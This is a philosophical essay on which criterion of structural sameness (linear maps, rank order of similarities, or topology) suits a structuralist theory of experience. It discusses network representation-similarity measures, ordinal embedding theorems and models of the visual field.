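The case for invertible linear maps generalises the example of the nine copies of a neuron, in which later neurons could cancel a change in the layer's distances. A layer of a network, or an area of a brain, affects behaviour only through the parts that use its activity, and these usually begin by taking weighted sums. If changing their weights can cancel a change in the layer, it is hard to see why the change in the layer should affect experience.

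### The argument from use

Kornblith and colleagues set out the argument for a layer with a table of activations X. The next layer multiplies X by its weights W, adds a constant β and applies a fixed function σ:

output = σ(XW + β)

Now replace X by XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W by A⁻¹W. Since

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

every output stays the same.

Suppose a layer of two units represents the four qualities P(0, 0), Q(1, 0), R(0, 2) and S(3, 3), and a unit in the next layer adds twice the first activation to the second. Its input is 0 for P, 2 for Q, 2 for R and 9 for S. If A stretches the first axis by three, the activations become (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (9, 3), and the weights change from 2 and 1 to 2/3 and 1. The inputs are still 0, 2, 2 and 9, but P, which was closer to Q than to R, is now closer to R.

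Tripling the whole space, which shrinks both weights to a third, is a special case, and so is rotation. The argument therefore gives a reason to ignore scale whether or not experience has an absolute unit, but it also gives a reason to ignore uneven stretching.

The step from networks to experience depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The two networks respond alike to every stimulus, and each state of one has the same role as the corresponding state of the other. A functionalist will therefore say that if the networks have experiences at all, they have the same ones. If the functionalist also thinks that the structure of the layer fixes the experience, their criterion for sameness of structure has to count the two layers as having the same structure despite A.

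However, a network cannot always produce XA, because most networks pass activations through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) work out which recodings a layer can produce by changing its own weights, so that the next layer can undo them. A purely linear layer can produce any invertible map. A ReLU layer can only reorder its units and multiply each by a positive number, and a layer with a sigmoid function can only reorder them. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds that GELU, another common function, also allows at most reordering and rescaling.

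Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did.

A ReLU network can therefore accommodate the stretch by three but not a rotation by 45 degrees. A functionalist can reply that an engineer could keep the outputs the same by adding a linear stage after the ReLU. That is true, but the two networks would then differ in their parts as well as their activity. Without such additions, the argument from use supports a different criterion for each kind of layer, and for most kinds that criterion is not sameness up to an invertible linear map.

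### Canonical correlation and regression

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats a unit as the vector of its responses to m stimuli. A layer is then the subspace that its units span, which contains every response pattern that a weighted sum of the units can produce. Mixing the units with an invertible matrix leaves this subspace unchanged, so two layers of equal size have the same structure by the linear criterion exactly when their subspaces coincide.

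Canonical correlation analysis measures how close they come to this. It looks for one weighted sum of units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli:

ρ₁ = max over u and v of corr(Xu, Yv)

It then finds the next best pair among the sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the subspaces coincide, every correlation is 1. Both correlations are 1 for the original four qualities and the stretched ones. If we move S instead, they are 1 and 0.9998. CKA, by contrast, gives a higher similarity score when we move S than when we stretch the qualities.

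Before comparing two layers, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance in activity and discard the rest, which they regard as mostly noise. In one layer of 512 units, 25 of the directions their method found gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. But as Kornblith and colleagues note, this trimming means an invertible linear map can change the result of the comparison. If A shrinks a direction far enough, that direction falls below the cut-off and is discarded.

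Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al. both credit Raghu et al. with the argument from use. Raghu et al. also give a more practical reason for ignoring linear maps. Doing so lets them compare layers with no natural alignment, such as those from different architectures.

Linear regression is the more common method for comparing networks with brains. It predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's units. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review, describes how Yamins and colleagues used it to predict recorded responses to images in the visual cortex of macaques, accounting for more than 54 per cent of the variance.

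An invertible linear map must work in both directions, but a regression tests only one. Suppose one system encodes lightness, red–green and blue–yellow, independently and with equal variance, and another encodes only lightness. Regression from the first to the second is perfect, even though the second is colour-blind, while regression from the second to the first explains only a third of the variance.

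The difference between the two directions of prediction is large in practice. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) compared an image network with 168 recording sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The recordings explained only 12 per cent of the variance in the network's units, while the network explained much more of the variance in the recordings. The share explained by the recordings rose to 29 per cent when the network was trained with a penalty that made its variance fall off faster from one direction in its activation space to the next. Some of this rise may come from the redistribution of variance alone, because the variance a regression explains can change under an invertible linear map of the predicted system, though not of the predicting one.

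All this work is about networks and recordings, and does not address whether a linear recoding preserves experience. The quality spaces of Clark, Rosenthal and Lee are based on similarities or distances, which linear maps can change. Colour science does have a space that fits the linear criterion. It represents each light by the mixture of three primary lights that matches it, and choosing different primaries changes the coordinates by an invertible linear map. But this space only captures which lights look the same, not how different two lights look when they don't match. So a structuralist who adopts the linear criterion for experience has to rely mainly on the argument from use.

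### Fifty colours in 4,096 units

A linear map with a shift can turn any triangle into any other, and any tetrahedron into any other. By the linear criterion, all sets of three qualities that form a triangle therefore have the same structure, as do all sets of four that form a tetrahedron.

Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let X and Y be two tables with n stimuli and p units, both of rank n. Rank n means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many units as stimuli. Let s be any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so no such measure can distinguish X from Y.

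The proof constructs a map from X to Y. Add p − n rows to X so that the enlarged table X′ is square and still has no redundant rows, and do the same for Y to get Y′. Both tables now have inverses, so we can define

A = X′⁻¹Y′

A is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Suppose we record the responses of a layer of 4,096 units to 50 colours. A has about 16.8 million entries, and the colours impose only 204,800 conditions on them (50 times 4,096). One network might arrange the colours nearly in a ring, and another might respond to each colour with an unrelated random pattern. A little noise is enough to give both tables full rank, and then they meet the linear criterion for having the same structure, even if we shuffle the colours in one of them. Subtracting the average response lowers the rank to 49, but they still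 meet the criterion, because we can map 49 of the rows in the same way and the last one follows.

This gives someone comparing networks a reason to use a different measure or more stimuli. An ontic structuralist who adopts the linear criterion must conclude that the two networks have the same colour experiences, if they have any, even though nothing in one of them reflects that red is more like orange than like green.

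Even with plenty of stimuli, the criterion has a mixed record. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of the same design from different starting weights, then matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA matched corresponding layers 99.3 per cent of the time, and canonical correlation did so 1.4 or 10.6 per cent of the time, depending on how they averaged the correlations. A likely reason is that canonical correlation weights all directions equally, including those that contain mostly noise. But in translation networks, tested on 75,804 words and parts of words, the better version of canonical correlation was right in 88 to 95 per cent of cases and linear CKA in 74 to 96 per cent, depending on which point in the layers they compared.

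### More stimuli and stricter maps

The obvious reply to the theorem is to use more stimuli. With 5,000 colours and 4,096 units, the theorem no longer applies. A structuralist can add that the structure of experience covers every quality the subject could have, so 50 colours are only part of it.

This works for people, who can tell apart far more than 50 colours, although the number of stimuli needed grows with the number of neurons. It does not help with a creature or network that has a large layer and only 50 colours in total. With no more colours to add, any two full-rank arrangements of its colours would still count as the same.

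Another reply is to restrict the map by fitting it on 40 of the colours and testing it on the other ten. A map that carries 40 random patterns onto a ring will almost certainly put the remaining ten in the wrong places. But many maps fit the 40 colours perfectly, so the test requires a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to prefer small weights, which favours directions with large variance. The result then depends on differences in scale between directions, which the linear criterion was supposed to ignore.

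*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping between a model and a brain in both directions, using the strictest class of maps that can predict one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. To find such a class, the researchers began with simulated animals, which were networks trained from different random seeds. Matching individual units was too strict and predicted poorly. When they used a seven-layer network as the map, it predicted hardly better than their best candidate and blurred the differences between the simulated animals' layers.

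Their best candidate undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and then reapplies the function. It works because the activations of two simulated animals were close to linearly related before the activation function, but only moderately so after it. This gives the linear criterion some support and suggests that it applies more to a neuron's input than to its firing rate. As a criterion for experience, however, it assumes that typical members of a species have the same structure of experience. A structuralist may want to find out whether they do, for instance when two people disagree about colours.

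### What noise brings back

The argument from use assumed that the weights can cancel A exactly and at no cost. Suppose instead that the layer adds random noise N to its activity after the recoding. The input to the next layer is then

(XA + N)A⁻¹W = XW + NA⁻¹W

If A shrinks an axis to a thousandth of its length, A⁻¹ multiplies the noise on that axis by a thousand. The next layer can still read out the axis in principle, but in practice there may be too much noise to do so.

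Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that this is what separates canonical correlation from CKA. They imagine a readout unit that tries to produce a target value z for each of M stimuli by choosing weights w to maximise

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw, with G = aC + bI

C is the covariance of the layer's activity, I is the identity matrix, a sets the penalty on activity in the readout unit, and b sets the penalty on strong weights. For each target, the best readout from one layer can be compared with the best readout from the other. Averaging their agreement over all possible targets, and normalising, gives canonical correlation if only activity is penalised (b = 0) and CKA if only strong weights are (a = 0). GULP includes both penalties. So the linear criterion is right only if strong weights carry no penalty. Harvey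 and colleagues compare the penalty on strong weights to the resources a brain uses to build and maintain strong synapses.

Penalizing large weights answers the objection raised by the theorem, because a map that turns random patterns into a ring usually needs very large weights in some directions. But with the penalty, stretching an axis makes a difference, so the linear criterion has been abandoned.

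Noise has this effect only if it enters after the recoding. If it enters before, A stretches it along with the signal, and the next layer undoes the stretch of both. Suppose each unit in the two-unit layer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. P and Q are 2 standard deviations apart, and P and R are 4 apart. If we stretch the first axis together with its noise, these distances are still 2 and 4. If the noise enters after the stretch, they are 6 and 4, and the system will confuse P with R more often than with Q.

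This suggests measuring distances in units of noise as a compromise. Such distances stay the same when a linear recoding applies to signal and noise together, and change when a recoding affects what the system can tell apart. The nine copies of a neuron also leave them unchanged, because perfect copies share the same noise and so add nothing to the distance. But as with just noticeable differences, a small distance can mean either that two states are alike or that noise makes them hard to tell apart.

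Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that networks with two linear layers can compute the same function with almost any geometry in the hidden layer. They arranged one layer's activity in the shape of an elephant. Requiring robustness to noise in the input still leaves this freedom, because that noise enters before the recoding, but the geometry is fixed up to rotation and reflection if the network must be as robust as possible to noise in its weights. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any classification in the training set.

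These results may explain why trained networks often resemble each other, if training favours robust solutions. They do not show that a less robust network with the same outputs would have different experiences.

### Why stop at linear maps?

Even without noise, the argument from use may not support the linear criterion. Braun and colleagues show that two networks can have the same outputs although no invertible linear map relates their hidden layers, for instance because one layer carries information that the later weights do not pass on. In their simulations, how well regression predicted one network's layer from the other's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. A functionalist who cares only about actual outputs therefore needs a looser criterion. The linear criterion suits someone who cares about all the information the next layer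 could read out, including any it does not use.

But later layers could read out more than linear sums. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures the similarity of two layers by how well each can be reconstructed from the other using only maps from a chosen family. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, similarity rose when the family included scaling as well as rotation, and rose again when it included all affine maps. Adding nonlinear maps could raise it further but not lower it. Two layers also often supported the same classifications when neither could be reconstructed well from the other.

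If several later layers together can undo a nonlinear recoding, the outputs again stay the same, and a functionalist has the same reason to ignore the recoding. The linear criterion depends on considering only the next layer. Someone who also considers the layers after it will end up with a criterion at least as loose as topological equivalence.

### When the reports stay the same

Suppose the network with the four qualities can also compare them, and it outputs Q when the task is to pick whether P is more like Q or R. If we stretch the layer and adjust the weights to compensate, the network's outputs don't change, so it still outputs Q, even though P is now closer to R than to Q in the layer.

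If the layer's distances fix the experience, the experience has changed and the answer has gone from true to false, even though the output is the same. Something similar might happen in people. Braun and colleagues cite evidence from several species and brain areas that the activity evoked by a stimulus drifts over time, and they point out that this drift need not change what the brain computes. Some of it may be rotation, which preserves distances. But if some of it is stretching, the way colours look may slowly change without anyone noticing. A structuralist who accepts this must give up functionalism. Such changes would also undermine the use of similarity judgements to construct quality spaces, because the judgements could stay the same while the experiences changed.

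If the experience instead stays the same, the layer's distances do not determine it, and we cannot yet infer what the experience is like from a match between neural distances and a quality space. This affects the evidence for V4 as the substrate of colour experience, because an invertible linear map could destroy the even spacing of the hues there while later areas could, noise aside, still read out exactly what they could before.

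## The case for rank order: which pairs are more alike than which

Stretching a layer can change whether P is closer to Q than to R, and subjects report comparisons of this kind most easily. Someone shown red, orange and green chips can say at once that the orange one is more like the red than like the green. They will also rate how alike orange and red are on a scale from 1 to 10, but it is harder to say what the rating means. One person's 8 may be another's 6, and the step from 2 to 3 may be larger than the step from 8 to 9. Squaring every rating would keep the pairs in the same order, so we would lose nothing that we had reason to believe in. Defenders of the rank-order criterion conclude that the structure of experience should include the order of the similarities but not their amounts.

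For an epistemic structuralist, that argument is almost enough. An ontic structuralist needs a further premise, because two subjects might agree about every comparison while their experiences still differ in amounts that nobody can measure. The ontic structuralist must say either that there are no such amounts or that the order already determines them. A theorem from 2014 gives some support to the second claim.

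People make mistakes when they judge order, so Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, assume that some of the answers they work with are the reverse of the truth. Answers can also depend on context, as *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* points out. But numerical ratings have both of these problems too, and they also lack a unit.

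### One anchor or two pairs

A triplet comparison has an anchor a and asks which of two other qualities is more like it:

d(a, b) < d(a, c)?

Psychologists have asked such questions since the work of Carl Stumpf in the late nineteenth century, according to Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*. A quadruplet comparison has no anchor and asks which of two separate pairs is more alike:

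d(a, b) < d(c, e)?

Four qualities allow 12 triplet comparisons and 3 quadruplet comparisons. Eight hues allow 168 and 210.

Triplet comparisons determine less than a rank order of all pairs. Suppose two reds lie at 0 and 1 on a line and two greens at 10 and 12, so that the greens differ from each other more than the reds do. If the second green moves to 10.5, the greens differ less than the reds. Yet whichever colour we take as the anchor, the other three still come in the same order of distance from it, so a subject would answer all 12 triplet questions as before. The answers don't reveal the change because they let us compare two pairs with no colour in common only through a chain, such as "PQ is shorter than PR, and PR is shorter than RS". No chain connects the reds with the greens here, since each colour is closest to the other member of its pair.

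The rank-order criterion requires every distance to keep its place in the ranking, so it includes comparisons between pairs that share a quality (triplets). Mathematicians usually count these among the quadruplets too. Comparing only pairs with no quality in common would miss some changes in the ranking. For example, stretching the first axis of the four-quality space by a factor of three leaves all three of those comparisons unchanged but reverses two of the 12 triplets.

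### How ranks become a map

Until about 1960, psychologists who wanted a map of similarities had to convert judgements into distances by a formula chosen in advance and then look for points that fitted those distances. The computer program that Shepard (1962) presented in *The Analysis of Proximities* assumes only that judged similarity falls as distance grows, by some fixed rule that doesn't have to be specified in advance.

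The program Meulman describes in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* begins with N points in N − 1 dimensions, where the distances can always be made to match the ranking. Three points, for example, can form a triangle with almost equal sides, and four a tetrahedron with almost equal edges, and the tiny differences in length can follow any ranking. The program then reduces the number of dimensions while keeping the distances as close to the right order as possible, and it selects the smallest number of dimensions in which the errors remain acceptable.

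Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal turned the procedure into a problem of statistical fit. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, defines a measure of how badly an arrangement violates the ranking and then minimises it. Suppose a subject ranks the pairs of our four qualities as PQ, PR, QR, RS, QS, PS, from most to least alike, and the program happens to start from the stretched arrangement. It first lists the current distances in the order of the ranking:

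3, 2, 3.61, 9.06, 6.71, 9.49

In two places a distance is larger than the one after it. The program therefore looks for the numbers that never fall along the list and lie as close as possible to these distances. Where two neighbours are in the wrong order, the best choice here is their average:

2.5, 2.5, 3.61, 7.88, 7.88, 9.49

The gap between the two lists gives the misfit, which Kruskal called stress:

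stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d stands for the current distances and d̂ for the adjusted numbers. The stress is 0.12. The program then moves the points a little in the direction that lowers the stress. P and Q should move closer together, and so should R and S, while the pairs P and R, and Q and S, should move apart. The program then computes the distances again and repeats the cycle until no small move lowers the stress.

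The subject supplied no amounts, but the finished map has distances and angles because the rank order imposes so many constraints. Apart from position, orientation and size, an arrangement of n points in a plane is described by 2n − 4 free numbers, which is 4 for four qualities and 96 for fifty. Fifty qualities also have 1,225 distances between them, all of which must be in the right order. As n grows, these constraints soon leave the points with hardly any room to move.

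### When order fixes distances

Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved that this room shrinks to nothing, as others had conjectured since the 1960s. Let x₁, …, xₙ be qualities in a region of d-dimensional Euclidean space, and let y₁, …, yₙ be points in a space of the same dimension whose distances have the same order. Suppose that more and more qualities fill the region ever more densely, while the y's stay within fixed bounds. Then for each n there is a similarity transformation gₙ such that

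max over i of ‖yᵢ − gₙ(xᵢ)‖ → 0

In other words, once we allow for shifting, rotation, reflection and a change of unit, the two arrangements become the same.

The reason rank order fixes a space's shape is easiest to see when the space has no gaps. Of all the points equally far from a and c, the midpoint is the closest to them. This description uses only order, so a map that preserves order sends midpoints to midpoints. Repeated halving gives quarters, eighths and eventually every proportion along a line. Order also determines which points are equally far from a given centre, so circles remain circles and the map cannot stretch one direction more than another.

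In a continuous quality space, then, rank order and similarity up to scale nearly coincide. Someone who adopts the rank-order criterion because they distrust amounts will still recover the proportions. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro 2015) shows that even triplets are enough, because the colours between the reds and the greens supply the missing chains. It also proves that, given the full order, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between sampled qualities.

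The original theorem assumes that we know the answer to every comparison. For 1,000 colours there are about 125 billion comparisons, more than any subject could make. Arias-Castro shows, however, that comparisons with a few landmark items can be enough, and the number of questions then grows only slightly faster than the number of items. In *Local Ordinal Embedding*, Terada and Luxburg (2014) prove that local comparisons are enough in the limit of many points.

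The assumption that both spaces are Euclidean and have the same number of dimensions is harder to relax. Replacing every distance in a space with its square root keeps the order the same, and the results still obey the rules for a distance, but a distance that was 100 times as large as another is now only ten times as large. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) addresses the uniqueness question for general metric spaces. Many of these do not fit into any Euclidean space of finite dimension, so the Euclidean approach does not carry over directly.

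A neural network can avoid the theorem without leaving Euclidean space, because it has dimensions to spare. A layer with at least n − 1 units can hold n colours at exactly the square roots of their original distances, so a layer of 4,096 units has room for 4,097 colours arranged in this way. Even a complete ring of hues, with no gaps at all, can change its proportions. Place each hue t, an angle from 0° to 360°, at

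(cos t, sin t, ½ cos 3t, ½ sin 3t)

This ring curls through four dimensions, and its distances have the same order as those of a flat circle. On the flat circle, two hues separated by a sixth of the circumference are half as far apart as opposite hues, but on the curled ring they are 63 per cent as far apart. The theorem does not rule this out, because a ring does not fill a region of the space it lies in. So the two criteria are nearly equivalent when we compare two three-dimensional colour spaces, but they can differ considerably when we compare a colour space with a layer or a brain area.

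Smell is a difficult case for another reason. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions it has, so we cannot yet say which space the order should be fitted into. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning asked people to line up unlabelled odours by similarity and arranged the results in a prism with six primary odours at its corners, but he had assumed the six primaries before he began.

### How far S can move

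With only a few qualities, order fixes much less. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes that one can perturb the points of a finite arrangement slightly without changing the order of their distances, as we did by moving S from (3, 3) to (3, 3.2). In a set of four, a point may be able to move much further. If P, Q and R stay where they are, S can move to any point (3, y) with y above 2.25 without changing the ranking of the six distances. At (3, 300), for example, S is about 300 units from each of the other points, and the ranking is the same.

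By the rank-order criterion, a subject for whom S differs moderately from P, Q and R therefore has the same structure of experience as one for whom S is utterly unlike them. Similarity up to scale counts the two structures as different, because the distances among P, Q and R are the same for both subjects, while S is farther from them for the second.

Adding a single quality, T, at (0, 4.5) removes most of this freedom. In the original space, S is more like R than like T, and preserving that order requires y to be below 3.25. S is also closer to T than to Q, which requires y to be above 2.81. S can still make the small move to 3.2, but it can no longer go to 300. Further qualities would narrow the range again, and the theorem describes what happens in the limit.

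### Counting the comparisons that agree

A network and a brain, or two networks, will almost never agree on every comparison. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose to count how many they agree on. Their Triplet Similarity Index is the share of triplets for which

sign( d_X(a, b) − d_X(a, c) ) = sign( d_Y(a, b) − d_Y(a, c) )

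The Quadruplet Similarity Index is the corresponding share for two pairs with no member in common. For the reds and greens, the triplet index is 1 and the quadruplet index is 1/3. (Soares and colleagues use a similar example, in which the difference within the second pair shrinks until it equals the difference within the first.) For the stretched four-quality space, the triplet index is 0.83 and the quadruplet index is 1. Some other linear maps do lower the quadruplet index.

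Two unrelated systems agree on a comparison half the time by chance, so both indices have an expected value of one half. This holds for any number of stimuli or dimensions, as long as ties are negligible. Soares and colleagues checked it with unrelated sets of random points, varying first the number of points in 500 dimensions and then the number of dimensions for 1,000 points. Both indices stayed at about 0.5, while CKA and two scores based on canonical correlation ranged over nearly the whole scale and in some settings indicated an almost perfect match.

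Without ties, the triplet index equals 1 exactly when every item has the same k nearest neighbours in both systems, for every k. If both systems rank the other items in the same order of distance from each anchor, the first k must match. Conversely, if the first k match for every k, the order must match too, because the same item joins the set each time k increases by one. A score that uses a single k ignores the order within the neighbourhood.

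CKA can fail to detect the same kind of disorder. Soares and colleagues shuffle the points within one of two clusters and show that CKA approaches 1 as the clusters move apart. If one system has 25 warm colours far away from 25 cool ones, and a second system has the warm colours in random order, the triplet index falls only to about 0.88, because most triplets do not depend on how the warm colours are arranged. A structuralist should not take 0.88 to mean that the experiences are nearly alike.

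In another test, Soares and colleagues took 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and displaced 2 per cent of them by larger and larger amounts. CKA eventually fell almost to zero, while the triplet index stayed close to 0.94. About 94 per cent of triplets contain no displaced point, so the index cannot fall below roughly that value however far the points move. This is useful in engineering, where a few extreme activations should not hide an otherwise good match, but it is less clearly an advantage for a theory of experience. The indices resist outliers because they do not depend on how far away an outlier is, which is also why S could move to 300 without changing them.

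The indices give sensible results on trained networks. Soares and colleagues followed an image classifier through training and compared its representation of 10,000 images at each stage with its final one. Both indices rose from about 0.5 to 1. When the comparison was with the final state of a network trained from a different starting point, they also rose but stayed below 1. In a second study, the researchers compared representations of images with those of their labels in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The larger models classified images more accurately (63.3, 68.1 and 75.4 per cent), and both indices rose with size. CKA fell between the medium and large models, where the number of dimensions changed from 512 to 768. Scores can still be close to chance. Soares and colleagues use a score of 0.57 to show how easy the indices are to interpret. That score means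 that the systems differ on 43 per cent of comparisons, when unrelated systems would differ on 50 per cent.

They also appeal to the uniqueness theorem to argue that agreement on order measures agreement on geometry. The theorem does not justify this conclusion for layers of several hundred units, because filling a region of 512 dimensions with even two points along each axis would take 2⁵¹² stimuli.

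### Spearman's correlation as a test of order

Neuroscientists have used the rank-order criterion for years, mostly without calling it a criterion. When they do representational similarity analysis with Spearman's coefficient, only the ranks of the distances count. Without ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣΔ² / ( m(m² − 1) )

where m is the number of distances in each dissimilarity matrix and Δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the stretched four-quality space, four pairs are off by one, so ΣΔ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, which is the 0.89 from the earlier comparison. A ρ of 1 requires every Δ to be zero, which is the rank-order criterion for the stimuli in question.

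Researchers who choose Spearman's coefficient to avoid assuming a linear relation between neural distance and judged dissimilarity reason as Kruskal did. A perfect Spearman correlation on eight hues shows that the pairs of hues fall in the same order on both measures, but with so few stimuli the proportions between the distances may still differ.

Kendall's coefficient, the main alternative, simply counts agreements and disagreements among all comparisons of distances. Soares and colleagues show that, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 and an adjustment for ties, it equals a weighted average of their two indices:

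4/(N + 1) · triplet index + (N − 3)/(N + 1) · quadruplet index

With 50 stimuli, triplets get only 8 per cent of the weight, so an analysis of this kind depends mostly on comparisons between pairs that share no stimulus, such as whether red and orange are more alike than blue and violet. Psychologists who use triplets never ask subjects such questions directly. If the subjects' quality space comes from triplets, most of the order that the analysis tests is inferred from the map.

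### The felt size of a difference

The obvious objection to rank order is that it ignores how large the differences are. If one person places red, orange and yellow at 0, 4 and 10, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10, both rank red and orange as the most alike pair and red and yellow as the least, even though red and orange are much closer together for the second person.

The theorem provides a good reply. If we add amber at 7 for both people, the first person finds orange more like amber than like red, and the second finds it more like red. Rank order can therefore preserve the size of the difference between red and orange, because that size consists in how the difference compares with others. Three colours gave too few comparisons. Humans see so many shades that two colour spaces with the same rank order can differ very little in their proportions, at least if both spaces are Euclidean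 and three-dimensional.

This reply needs there to be facts about the comparisons, and Rosenthal doubts that there is always a fact about whether red is more like turquoise or more like forest green. Terada and Luxburg's result lets a defender of rank order give up comparisons between distant colours and use only those between close ones. But the defender then relies more heavily on the assumption that the space is Euclidean. In a Euclidean space, a large distance along a straight line is the sum of the small ones along it, and the evidence from hearing suggests that judged differences do not always add up in this way. If they don't, the map built from local comparisons may give large differences the wrong size.

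The reply can fail for qualities on a single scale, even when the order is complete. Suppose a creature feels every degree of pressure from 0 to 1 and has one sensation of pain, at 10 on the same scale. Moving the pain to 20 changes no comparison, because it still differs from every pressure more than any two pressures differ from each other, and it still differs most from the faintest one. A theorem by Arias-Castro and colleagues shows that this could not happen in two or more dimensions, provided the qualities fill some ball, however small. The qualities in the ball that are equally unlike the pain would form an arc, and its curvature would depend on how far away the pain is. Intensity has only one dimension, so there is no arc from which to work out the distance. Pain is a problem for similarity up to scale only if pains cannot be compared with anything else, but it is a problem for rank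 order even if they can.

A defender of rank order can reply that there is no further fact for the creature to be right or wrong about, since it would make every comparison in the same way. That depends on whether "which is larger?" is the only question a subject can answer about two differences. The direct estimates behind Stevens's power law suggest that people can also say how many times larger one sensation is than another, although their numbers might reflect only ranks. We could test this for differences between colours. If someone judges one difference to be twice a second, and the second to be three times a third, they should judge the first to be six times the third, which ranks alone do not predict. If people's answers multiply in this way, they know more about their experience than its order, and the rank-order criterion leaves out something it should include.

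## The case for topology: neighbourhood and connection without distance

Some comparisons have no clear answer, such as whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. They are awkward for anyone who wants to rank all the distances in a quality space, but a defender of topology can leave them open. On the topological view, structure depends on which qualities shade into which others. Red shades into orange, and so on through the other hues back to red. Low notes also shade into higher ones, but going up never leads back to the first note. So hues form a loop and pitches form a line, and bending or stretching can't turn one into the other.

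Topological equivalence also preserves the number of dimensions. Most people need to mix three primary lights to match every colour they can see, while people with the severe form of red–green colour blindness need only two. Their colour space is a surface instead of a solid, so its structure differs from that of most people's colour space by the topological criterion.

The main attraction of topology is that we are surer of facts like these than of almost anything else about the structure of experience. A topologist does not have to choose between Fechner's logarithm and Stevens's power law for loudness, because a continuous and reversible change turns one scale into the other. If greens take up more of the loop for you than for me, our experiences may differ, or one of us may have noisier vision or use rating scales differently. In topology, the difference doesn't count in any of these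 cases, which is convenient if it is mostly noise but a mistake if it is part of the experience.

### Overlapping objects and regions of the visual field

A topological description of experience has to say what the points are and which sets of points form neighbourhoods. Theorists who have tried to give one have mostly focused on the layout of a single experience at one moment, and less on quality spaces.

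Robert Prentner proposed a "phenomenal space" of this kind in 2019. According to Kleiner and Ludwig, its elements are mental objects and its basic relation is overlap, from which Prentner hoped to derive a topology that would account for the unity of experience. In the derivation that *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* describes, overlap gives a relation of parthood (on the usual definition, x is part of y if everything that overlaps x also overlaps y). Parthood gives a relation of connection, which in turn gives an operation that enlarges a set of objects by adding what is connected to it. The corresponding operation in a topology is closure, and applying it twice must give the same result as applying it once. Prentner's operation doesn't guarantee this, so he gets only a weaker structure, a pre-topology.

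The same thing would happen with hues. Suppose we have a finite number of them in a loop and connect each to its two neighbours. Starting from red, the operation adds the hues on either side, then the next two, and so on around the loop. Repeating it until nothing changes would give a proper closure, but the closure of every hue would be the whole loop, so we could no longer tell from the topology that red borders on orange and not on green.

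Kleiner and Ludwig take a different route. Their points are positions in the visual field, and their closed sets are the regions of the field. They start from a thesis of Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, on which any set of phenomenal states that a subject has at a time comes with a further state, namely what it is like to have all of them together. Taken literally, the thesis leads to a regress, because the further state belongs to new sets that need further states of their own. Kleiner and Ludwig therefore apply it only to sets that the subject experiences as unified. In vision these include regions, and regions seem to obey the axioms for closed sets. The whole field is a region, the shared part of several regions is a region, and so is any two regions taken together. (The empty set comes for free.)

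A patch at the left edge of the field and another at the right edge are not obviously unified in the relevant sense. There is also a problem if the field has only finitely many positions and each is the intersection of some regions. Each position is then itself a region, and so is any set of positions, since we can form it by joining them. The result is the discrete topology, which contains no information about how the field's positions are connected.

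In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019), Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi describe the visual field without points, as made up of spots of every size. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* lists the relations among the spots: each spot overlaps itself, partly overlaps some others, fuses with those it is connected to, includes some spots, and is included in others. Haun and Tononi think that a spot's location and size follow from relations like these.

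None of this is a claim that topology is enough for sameness of experience. The visual field has the same topology whether you are looking at a red wall or a green one. In an abstract that the organisers of the Seminar Mind-Matter Relation 2018 circulated as *Talk by Robert Prentner next Tuesday* (2018), Prentner calls this part of his work "primarily epistemological in scope". In *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026), he replaces phenomenal spaces with networks of possible experiential states. The relation between two states may be a plain yes or no, a probability or a weight, and it may stand for succession, similarity or entailment. A weight can be a distance, so he no longer restricts himself to topological relations. Kleiner and Ludwig credit the neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry, who published *The topological space of subjective experience* in 2022, with the conjecture that the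 visual content of experience has a topology, but this conjecture does not address whether topology is sufficient.

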